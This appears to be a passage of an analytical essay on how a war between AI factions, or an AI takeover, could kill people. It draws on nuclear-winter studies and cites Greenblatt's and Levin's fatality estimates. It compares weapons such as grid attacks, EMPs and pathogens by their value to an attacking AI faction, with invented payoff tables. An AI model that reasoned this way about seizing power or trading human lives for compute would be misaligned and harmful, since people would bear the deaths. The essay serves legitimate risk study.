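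4. The soot blocks sunlight, the land cools, and harvests shrink or fail.

According to Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cooling in a nuclear winter would begin within weeks and be deepest two to three years after the war.

Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries, and ran them for six amounts of soot, three of which are in the table.

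| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Fall in crop calories | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

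In the largest war, hunger kills about 15 times as many people as the explosions do. Most of the hungry live in countries that no bomb hit.

These death tolls depend on how people respond as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, that people would eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country would feed as many people as it could and give the rest nothing. In the same model, ending trade would leave about 5 percent of people, or 350 million, short of food even without a war. The loss of trade may therefore cause more of the deaths in the smallest war than the cold does.

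Xia and colleagues found that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world. These measures would not be enough with 150 million tonnes. The model leaves out fuel and fertilizer shortages, which would make things worse, and cold-tolerant crops and greenhouses, which would help.

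### How much soot would rise

Scientists mostly agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the dispute to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, as in the smallest war above. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometers, where the weather soon removes it. The cooling was slight, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead started its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already near that height, the cooling resembled earlier results, so the disagreement is mainly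 about the fires and smoke rather than the climate.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the fire simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ran for too short a time, and ignored the heat that moisture releases when it condenses in a smoke cloud. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers tried a range of fuel levels, defended the wind speed and the simulation's length, and agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research. They conceded that their simulation had produced no firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

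The objection about moisture seems the most serious, because soot rose much higher in later simulations with moist air than in simulations with dry air. But moisture matters much less if the Los Alamos team is right that no firestorm would form.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) studied the same war and got a result between the other two. According to ZME Science, it found that fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect.

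Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists in this dispute largely divide by employer. Those at universities and civilian laboratories usually find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons usually doubt it. This is a reason to be careful with both sides, but it doesn't show which is right. The result from Wagman's team at Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

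Medium-sized nuclear wars have been studied less. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025) modeled 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot and found years of cooling, but also a brief warming in the first northern summer. Robock and another reviewer thought the paper had not explained the warming properly.

Congress asked for an independent review of the whole question. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives no estimate of deaths, and the committee that wrote it did no modeling of its own. The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and is especially large for fires and human behavior. It also concluded that plausible nuclear wars today are far smaller than those in the studies of the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000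 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest war.

The estimate of 5 billion deaths therefore seems to apply to an extreme case. A famine that killed hundreds of millions of people is more plausible, at least if a war burned many dense cities. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

### What the same cooling would do to machines

A war between AI factions would have to burn cities to cause a nuclear winter. Fires from strikes on ports, city power stations and chip factories in a place like Hsinchu would have much more fuel than fires at data centers in deserts or on ranchland, where there is little to burn.

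Robock and other scientists have argued that nuclear winter should deter even a successful attacker, because the attacker's own harvests would fail too. They call this danger "self-assured destruction," according to Ross. It would be much less of a deterrent to an AI faction that didn't need people, because machines don't need food. The faction would still need electricity, though, and some electricity comes from sunlight, which a nuclear winter would dim.

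*The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production* (Varne, Blouin and colleagues, 2024) models wind and solar power after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It finds that in a world that gets all its energy from those two sources, output would fall by 59 percent in the first year and take more than ten years to recover fully. The table shows how much would be left in the first year.

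| | Northern countries outside the tropics | Tropics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar power | 0 to 20% | About 45% |
| Wind power | About 65% | About 40% |

A northern faction that got half its electricity from each source would keep about a third to two-fifths of its supply. It could run its most important machines and switch off the rest until the sky cleared, but people cannot suspend their need for food. If the world's food supply fell by 59 percent from its 2010 level and were shared equally, each person would have about 1,170 kilocalories a day, roughly what a body uses at complete rest.

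If soot from burning cities blocked sunlight, today's energy system would lose far less than the imagined one, because wind and solar supply only about 5 percent of the world's primary energy. Gas and nuclear power stations don't need sunlight, and solar panels on satellites would be above the soot. A faction that relied on solar farms on the ground would therefore have a selfish reason not to burn cities that a faction relying on nuclear reactors would lack.

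Studies of nuclear winter don't seem to have covered data centers, so we have to infer how it would affect them. Cold air would make cooling easier, although water pipes might freeze. As long as the machines depended on workers and suppliers, losing them would be a much bigger problem than the weather.

### Lasting fallout

Fallout from nuclear weapons weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. Varne and colleagues cite an estimate that fallout in the countries attacked would be a concern for a year at most, even with Cold War arsenals.

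Damaged nuclear reactors can contaminate land for much longer, partly because they release cesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. Governments move people off such land mainly to prevent cancer, at radiation doses far too low to disturb a chip. A data center there could keep running after the people had left, but repairs would be slow, as at a site covered in poison.

### An industry with no room for people

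A machine economy could make places unlivable even in peacetime. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional future in which robots do nearly all the work and own much of the economy. Covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming them, and pollution that is toxic to people builds up because it doesn't affect machines. Most people starve, although nobody intends to kill them.

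A data center industry running on solar power would need roughly 15,000 gigawatts of demand to cover a tenth of the world's cropland with panels. That is nearly a thousand times the capacity of all the sites in Epoch AI's directory, but an industry that doubled every year would grow that much in ten years. The estimate assumes that the world has about 15 million square kilometers of cropland and that a solar farm averages 10 watts per square meter, so a 1-gigawatt data center needs about 100 square kilometers of panels. That much good wheat land could feed around 140,000 people. The industry would probably use deserts first, since they are sunnier and cheaper.

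Waste heat from industry could also make the planet too hot for people. An industry that gave off 10¹⁶ watts would warm the Earth by about 4°C, according to the figures in Freitas's calculation for molecular replicators. That output is about 850 times the world's average power demand, or just under ten doublings. Two more doublings would bring the warming to roughly 15°C, which would make it deadly to be outdoors in much of the tropics, though chips could still run with suitable cooling. Solar power would add much less heat than fusion or fission reactors, because most of the sunlight that reaches the panels would have warmed the ground anyway.

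### Greenblatt's estimates

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discusses this kind of expansion in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He assumes that misaligned AI systems, which seriously violate their developers' intentions, have already seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would then die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

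Greenblatt thinks people could die during an AI takeover, be killed by an AI that wants them dead, or die as a byproduct of industrial growth. He thinks an AI is unlikely to want people dead. He puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

An AI would give up very little by keeping people alive, which is why these numbers aren't higher. Greenblatt expects keeping them alive to delay the expansion by probably less than a month and to use well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually control. Even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough, and he thinks there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that an AI would have one. That preference might come from the AI's training, or from a deal with someone who cared about people. But an AI with only a slight preference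 might still ruin the environment and keep the survivors in a shelter.

Competition could remove this restraint. Greenblatt gives the example of an industrial race between several AIs that can't reach an agreement, in which any AI that tried to spare people would lose a substantial part of its resources. A lone AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a month for people's sake, but a faction that waited could lose a war to a rival that didn't. If both factions' industries double every year, the one that waits will be about 6 percent smaller than its rival from then on. If they double every month, it will be half the size.

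This seems a good reason to think that war would make indifferent AI systems more dangerous. It also suggests a remedy. Two factions that each slightly preferred to spare people could both safely wait if each could check that the other was waiting too.

### Levin's reply

John Clark Levin (2026), who has a high opinion of Greenblatt's work, thinks an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely. He expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction, and gives four reasons:

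- People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or decide to exterminate them.
- Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, after which the toll can jump.
- Only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. Levin compares this with airliner crashes, which seldom kill about half of those on board.
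- A rogue AI might behave irrationally, and so kill people even when sparing them would be cheap.

The two sets of estimates are easy to confuse because most of Levin's also cover futures in which no AI takes over.

| | Greenblatt | Levin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of people killed if AI takes over | About 50% | About 89% |
| Chance of extinction | About 25% if AI takes over | 29% overall, including cases where a tiny remnant survives in captivity |
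| Chance that between 1% and 99% of people die | Not given | 8% overall |
| Chance that fewer than 1% die | Not given | 63% overall |

All these numbers are personal judgments, and they concern AI takeover rather than a war between AI factions. In such a war, no side has won yet, and the fighting could cause most of the deaths.

Levin's argument about the narrow range is weaker for a war, because people are spread over a whole planet and would not all face the same conditions, as passengers in an airliner crash do. In Xia and colleagues' model, nuclear war kills between about 4 and 85 percent of humanity, directly and through hunger, depending on the amount of soot, and Australia does far better than most countries. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* also describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. A war between AI factions could therefore easily kill a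 large fraction of people and leave the rest alive, at least until one faction won.

Levin's point about hospitals and grids applies better to such a war. A country can lose a few power stations with few deaths, but if it loses a few more, it can become unable to pump water or repair anything.

### Robots at Chernobyl and Fukushima

Radiation has stopped many machines sent into damaged nuclear plants. Gizmodo reports that the Soviet government used about 60 robots to clear debris after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and that many broke down. Valery Legasov, a Soviet nuclear scientist, said that where the radiation was very high, "the electronics quit working." Anderson reports in *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup* that the official in charge of the decontamination admitted having to give up on machines and use human labor.

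Because of the radiation, each worker could spend at most 40 seconds on the roof, and many of them later died or developed cancer. Radiation there reached 3,000 roentgens an hour at times and 10,000 in some places, according to another article from Gizmodo, or roughly 30 and 100 Gy an hour. At the higher rate, a person would receive 4 Gy in about two and a half minutes, while a chip would take an hour and a half to receive 150 Gy. Apart from their problems with radiation, the robots lacked the skill to remove some of the debris, but Hackaday's *The Many Robots That Ventured Into The Chernobyl NPP #4 Reactor* (2023) credits them with saving countless lives.

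Robots had similar trouble at Fukushima, the Japanese plant where several reactors melted down in 2011. By March 2016, five robots sent into the reactors had failed to return, according to Fortune (2016). In February 2017, a cleaning robot designed to withstand 1,000 sieverts had to turn back when its cameras failed after two hours. For gamma rays, one sievert is about the same as one gray. The radiation was an estimated 650 sieverts an hour, enough to give a person 4 sieverts in 22 seconds. A scorpion-shaped robot that followed it also failed, but Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plant's owner blamed a technical flaw.

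Other robots at Fukushima did well. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* describes how two PackBots recorded the first video inside three of the reactor buildings in April 2011. Boston Dynamics says its four-legged robot Spot never failed in radiation tests, even at about 246 years' worth of the allowable human dose. If the allowable dose is the American limit for radiation workers, 0.05 sieverts a year, the total was only about 12 sieverts, roughly three times the dose that kills half of the people who receive it and go untreated.

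The cleaning robot lasted two hours where a person would have received a fatal dose in under a minute, so these failures don't show that robots are more fragile than people. Radiation would be far weaker over most of the area that fallout covers, and ordinary electronics would probably survive it. But the accidents show that a machine can become useless long before radiation destroys all of it, since a robot can't find its way once its cameras fail.

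### Clean factories and spare parts

The most delicate part of an AI faction might be the factory, or fab, that makes its chips. A soot particle is wider than the smallest features of an advanced chip, so fabs keep their air far cleaner than a hospital's. They also make their water far purer than drinking water needs to be. People can live with air and water that would ruin a fab's chips. Smoke from burning cities would clog the fab's filters, and some of the factories that supplied its chemicals might no longer exist.

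A faction could run for some time without a chip factory. If 10 percent of its computers failed each year, as in the earlier invented example, 35 percent would still work after ten years, about as long as a severe nuclear winter would last. Billions of people could starve long before then, but any survivors could farm again when the sunlight returned. The faction's remaining computers would keep failing unless it had robots that could rebuild a chip factory and all its suppliers.

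## Which weapons a rational AI faction would choose

Economists call a choice rational if the chooser expects it to serve its own goals best, whatever those are. A faction that still needed chip factories, for example, would have a selfish reason not to ruin them. A rational faction could therefore spare people for purely selfish reasons, or kill millions of them even if killing people was not one of its goals.

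### The weapons side by side

The table compares seven kinds of attack. The ratings are rough judgments based on weapons physics, past bombing and the strikes of 2026, and the details of a real war could change them.

| Attack | Effect on enemy compute | Risk to the attacker's own machines | Speed | Chance of capture | Ease of defense | Direct harm | Indirect harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
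| Cyberattack | Stops many machines, often briefly | High if both sides run the same software | Seconds to months | Best | Moderate for a faction, hard for hospitals | Very low | Low, unless it breaks the grid |
| Microwave weapon | Stops one building, sometimes briefly | Low | Hours | Fair | Easy with shielding | Very low | Low per building |
| Drones or missiles against data centers | Destroys sites above ground | Low | Hours to days | Poor | Hard, unless sites are buried or scattered | Low at remote sites, higher in cities | Depends on who uses the site |
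| Bombing the public grid | Stops sites that lack their own power | High on a shared grid | Days to weeks | Fair, since the chips survive | Moderate, with separate power | Low if the weapons are accurate | Very high if repairs take months |
| High-altitude EMP | Uncertain, over a huge area | High in the same region | Instant | Poor | Moderate for a data center, hard for a town | Almost none | Very high |
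| Nuclear bunker buster | Destroys buried sites | Low outside the blast | Under an hour | None | Hard, except by digging deeper or scattering | Hundreds to over a million casualties | High |
| Pathogen or poison | None, but stops repairs | None, though it may kill the attacker's workers | Days to weeks | Good if the attacker has robots | Easy for a fully automated faction | Very high | High |

A rational AI faction would not choose lasers, because they mainly stop drones, or neutron bombs, because they would wreck the building it wanted to capture. Corrosives act too slowly to matter much, and nobody has built a molecular replicator.

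No weapon is best at everything, so a faction would probably combine several. It might hack the sites it hoped to keep and attack the rest with drones.

### A worked example

Suppose two factions have 100 units of compute each, and one is deciding how to attack the other. It judges each option by the lead it expects to have in a year. The numbers here are invented.

| Attack | Chance it works | Rival's loss if it works | Cost to the attacker | Expected gain | Expected deaths |
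| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 60% | 40 | 1 | 23 | 100 |
| Drones | 80% | 40 | 5 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Grid attack | 70% | 60 | 5 | 37 | 30,000 |
| EMP | 60% | 60 | 10 | 26 | 50,000 |

The expected gain from an attack is the chance of success times the rival's loss, minus the cost. For the grid attack, this is 0.7 × 60 − 5 = 37, which makes it the best option for an attacker that considers only expected gain.

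The next table changes one thing about the attacker at a time:

- If it shares a grid with its rival, a blackout or a pulse costs it as much compute as it costs the rival.
- If it can keep the machines it hacks, each one counts twice, because the rival loses it and the attacker gains it.
- If it fears retaliation, it expects a counterattack to cost 50 units. The chance of one is 10 percent after a cyberattack, which the rival may be unable to trace, 50 percent after drones, 60 percent after a grid attack and 90 percent after an EMP.
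- If it cares about people, it treats every 1,000 deaths as a loss of one unit.

| Attack | Starting case | Shares a grid | Can keep hacked machines | Fears retaliation | Cares about people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 23 | 23 | 47 | 18 | 22.9 |
| Drones | 27 | 27 | 27 | 2 | 26 |
| Grid attack | 37 | −5 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| EMP | 26 | −10 | 26 | −19 | −24 |
| Best choice | Grid attack | Drones | Cyberattack | Cyberattack | Drones |

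Indifference to people changes the choice only in the starting case, where an indifferent attacker uses the grid attack instead of drones, raising expected deaths from 1,000 to 30,000. An attacker that shares a grid, can keep hacked machines or fears retaliation avoids attacking the grid out of self-interest, so it makes the same choice whether or not it cares about people.

Even slight concern for people would prevent that switch. The grid attack gains 10 more units than the drones and kills 29,000 more people, so an attacker that would give up one unit to save 2,900 lives would use the drones. An attacker that gives no weight to deaths would still score the grid attack at 37, and choose it, even if it killed 3 million people.

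The defender can also change the attacker's choice. If it gives its data centers their own power, so that it loses only 10 units in a grid attack, the attack's score falls to 2 and even an indifferent attacker prefers drones.

### Offense dominance

A faction also has to decide how much to spend on attack and how much on defense. Offense dominance means that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in 1978. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), he considered both how far money spent on attack goes compared with money spent on defense, and how much a side gains by moving first.

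Jervis used the idea to explain when the "security dilemma" is most dangerous. In this dilemma, a country that arms to protect itself can make its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. If countries can defend themselves cheaply, they can all be fairly safe at once, but when attack has the advantage, even a country that only wants to keep what it has may see a reason to strike. A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can have the same effect. Before the First World War, European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defenders an enormous advantage.

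Some scholars describe the balance between offense and defense as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defense that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same.

In their model of hacking, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them at random with equal effort. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed.

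| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond the halfway point it helps the defender, who has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe also point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favor the defender.

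Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most software, so it is unclear which half of the table describes it. If a faction repaired its software immediately, that software would probably fit the second half long before hospital software did.

Their model of a ground invasion produces the same pattern and fits a faction guarding several data centers fairly well. Suppose there are ten sites, each site has room for at most one unit of force from each side, and an attacker needs twice the defender's force at a site to break through. If each side has two units, the defender can put only 0.2 at every site. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two sites, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender can put 0.5 at every site, which is enough to stop a full unit.

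Missiles probably never reach that turning point. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one missile, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors leave 2 that get through on average, and 100 against 100 leave 20. More missiles get through as both sides grow in proportion, and defenders probably couldn't pack interceptors densely enough to block them all, because the interceptors would interfere with each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be different, since defensive drones could hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn, but they are unsure. Microwave weapons could also help defenders, if they work as well in war as in demonstrations.

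### Fixed sites and scattered copies

For now, cheap drones probably have the advantage over large data centers. The 2026 strikes support this, though comparing a drone's price with its target's exaggerates the advantage. A drone has to get past the defenses, so it is fairer to compare its price with the cost of stopping it. If stopping a $5,000 drone takes a $50,000 interceptor (an invented price), the defender spends ten times as much as the attacker. But if a microwave pulse can stop dozens of drones for the price of some electricity, the drones' advantage could disappear within the microwave weapon's short range.

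Keeping copies in many places makes an AI much harder to eliminate than to cripple. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each site that holds a copy, its chance of destroying every site is 36 percent when there are 20 sites and 0.6 percent when there are 100. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. That may not be true of hacking, because one flaw in shared software could expose every copy at once.

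### Why fear can lead to a large, early attack

Suppose two factions each have 100 units of compute, and one destroys 60 of the other's in a surprise attack. The victim strikes back with its remaining 40 units and does 40 percent as much damage, destroying 24 units. The attacker ends up with 76 units and the victim with 40. If neither attacks, both keep 100.

A faction that only wants to keep as much compute as possible would do best in peace. But if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival is about to attack, it should attack first. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 percent of the victim's compute instead of 60 percent, the attacker would keep 91 units and the victim 10, and the threshold would fall to 10 percent. In this simple model, the threshold always equals the share of the victim's compute that would survive a surprise attack.

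Each faction knows that its rival can do the same calculation, and so has reason to think an attack more likely. Fear on one side can therefore increase fear on the other, and the two might end up at war even if both prefer peace. Better protection makes this less likely by raising the threshold, provided it protects compute as well as stored copies.

The attack would probably be large, because whatever it missed could strike back. It might also come early. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay about states during a period of very fast AI progress, notes that a country might start a war before its rival acquired a technology that could wipe out the country's ability to retaliate, perhaps while the technology was still in development.

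In a pseudonymous essay, A. Nobody predicts that a war between AI systems would consist of one overwhelming strike, carried out mostly by hacking. The attacker would wait until it could reach every backup, and people might see only an advanced AI system failing for no apparent reason. This would be the least harmful kind of war for bystanders. But a faction that waits to find every backup gives up the chance to attack early. A frightened faction might not wait, and might choose a weapon that can disable machines it hasn't located. A blackout or an EMP can do that, and both are among the weapons that harm people most.

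A. Nobody also gives a reason to attack people even if they aren't useful to a rival. As long as people can build AI systems, they can create new competitors, so even a fully automated faction could have a use for pathogens. But a faction that controlled the world's chip factories could prevent new competitors much more easily, so this motive would be strongest while the faction couldn't control them.

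AI factions may fare worse when attack has a moderate advantage than when it has a very large one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. The model doesn't count losses to bystanders, who could suffer long after a short war. An EMP attack, for example, could be over in minutes and leave people without power for months.

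### Why the factions might make a deal

War destroys things that both sides could have used, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such deals exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to war between AI systems and people. Much of his argument also fits war between AI factions.

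Suppose two factions are competing for 100 units of compute, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 units. Each then expects half of the remaining 80, or 40 units, from a war. Any division that gives both more than 40, such as 50 each, is better for both than war. If one side has only a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects 24 units and its rival 56, so a division of 34 and 66 would leave both better off than war.

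This doesn't require the factions to like each other or share any values. In an online discussion of a paper by Leonard Dung, one commenter argued that economists already model firms and countries as caring nothing for each other, yet these models don't predict constant war. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems with conflicting goals must fight.

But the factions would count only the losses that matter to them. Suppose a war would use up 20 units of compute and kill 10 million people. Two factions indifferent to human deaths would see only the 20 units as a reason to make a deal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) make a similar point in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, where they warn that a conflict that is bad for people might not be bad for the AI systems fighting it. A deal could also be bad for people, for example if two factions agreed to divide the world's farmland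 and cover it with solar panels.

### Secrets and bluffs

A deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If they are fighting over 100 units and a war would destroy 20, both can gain from a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning total less than 125 percent. When each side puts its chance at 60 percent, each expects 48 units from fighting, so they can still divide the 100 in a way that benefits both. At 65 percent, each expects 52, and no division can satisfy both.

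More destructive weapons make a deal easier to reach. If war destroyed half the compute, neither side could expect more than 50 units from fighting, even if it was certain to win, so the two sides could always agree on an even split.

Goldstein gives several reasons why people and AI systems might misjudge each other. AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. Two AI factions might analyze evidence more similarly than a person and an AI would, but they would still keep secrets from each other.

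Cyberweapons make secrecy especially hard to overcome. A faction that has found a way into its rival's computers can't prove this without helping the rival block it. The rival may therefore mistake a real threat for a bluff and refuse a deal it would otherwise have accepted.

AI systems might have a way around this that governments lack, which is to let each other inspect their software. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study computer agents that can inspect each other and set conditions on what they reveal. One agent might reveal its real strength only if the other had committed not to exploit the information. This could prevent some wars, but each faction would need proof that the software it inspected was actually in control, with no hidden copy following different orders.

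### Deals that won't last

Even two factions that agree about their relative strength may be unable to trust each other if that strength is changing. Suppose 100 units of compute are available every year for ten years, and a war at any point would permanently reduce that to 80. One faction has a 50 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 20 percent chance next year. If it fights now, it expects 40 units a year, or 400 in all.

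If the faction waits, its rival can at most give it all 100 units in the first year. After that, the rival has no reason to offer more than the 16 units a year that the weakened faction could expect from fighting. The total is 244, well below 400. The rival could promise more, but it would have an incentive to break that promise once it was stronger.

A deal would be possible if the change were small enough. For example, if the faction's chance fell only to 47 percent next year, it could get up to 438 units by waiting. Goldstein therefore thinks sudden jumps in AI ability are more dangerous than steady growth. Sabotage can slow a rival without open war, but it gives the rival another reason to fear what comes next.

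Compute makes these deals harder because it is both the prize and a source of strength. A faction that gives up ten data centers to keep the peace leaves its rival better able to demand ten more. Goldstein compares this to disputes over high ground, which helps whoever holds it win the next battle.

Compute is easy to divide. Fearon also considered disputes over things the two sides can't share, and Powell (2006) argued that these are really problems of trust. Two factions could divide the chips, or take turns using them, if each believed the other would keep to the arrangement.

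### Limits on a war already under way

Factions that failed to avoid a war might still agree to limit it. Countries at war have often observed limits, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas, without signing an agreement. These limits work because each side recognizes the line and expects the other to respect it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement "focal points."

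Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to choose it too.

People and AI systems would struggle to find focal points because they have so little in common. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, so people can't offer to spare its civilians if it spares theirs. Data centers inside human cities also make geographic limits harder to draw.

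Two AI factions would have much more in common with each other than with humans. Both would have chips, power stations and stored copies of their models, and they could agree not to attack some of these. Such limits would protect what the factions value, and people would benefit only by accident, for example if both factions used the public grid and agreed not to attack it. A ban on pathogens would be worthless to two automated factions, since neither would lose anything if the other broke it.

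Goldstein suggests giving an AI that is indifferent to human deaths a reason to avoid causing them. The idea comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1955 proposed publishing "price lists" for attacks. People could announce which group of computers they would destroy for each city an AI attacked. In the worked example, a penalty of one unit per 1,000 deaths was enough to make the AI prefer drones to the grid attack. The threat would work only while people could tell which faction was responsible and had weapons that could reach the computers.

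The factions might not be united enough to keep any of these agreements. A reader discussing *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that its argument assumes one human side and one AI side. A real faction might contain several AI systems and groups of people, and an agreement made by some of them might not bind the rest.

### Whether rivalry could protect people

If rival AI systems can avoid a ruinous war, people might be safer with several of them than with one. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that one AI might block another's plan to exterminate people. It could do so without caring about people, if it expected their extinction to help its rival more than itself. AI systems might also agree on rules and punish any system that broke them, whereas nobody could restrain a single dominant AI that made a terrible mistake.

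This seems plausible for deliberate attacks. A faction that relied on human technicians would have good reason to help stop a pathogen, since people are much more fragile than machines. Some factions might compete for human allies by offering them protection.

However, the argument depends on a strong assumption. The paper defines competition between AI systems as a situation in which none of them can destroy or control the others, which is close to assuming that defense has the advantage. If a surprise attack could destroy 90 percent of a rival's compute, the same rivalry would give each side a reason to strike first, and neither would gain anything by protecting people it didn't need.
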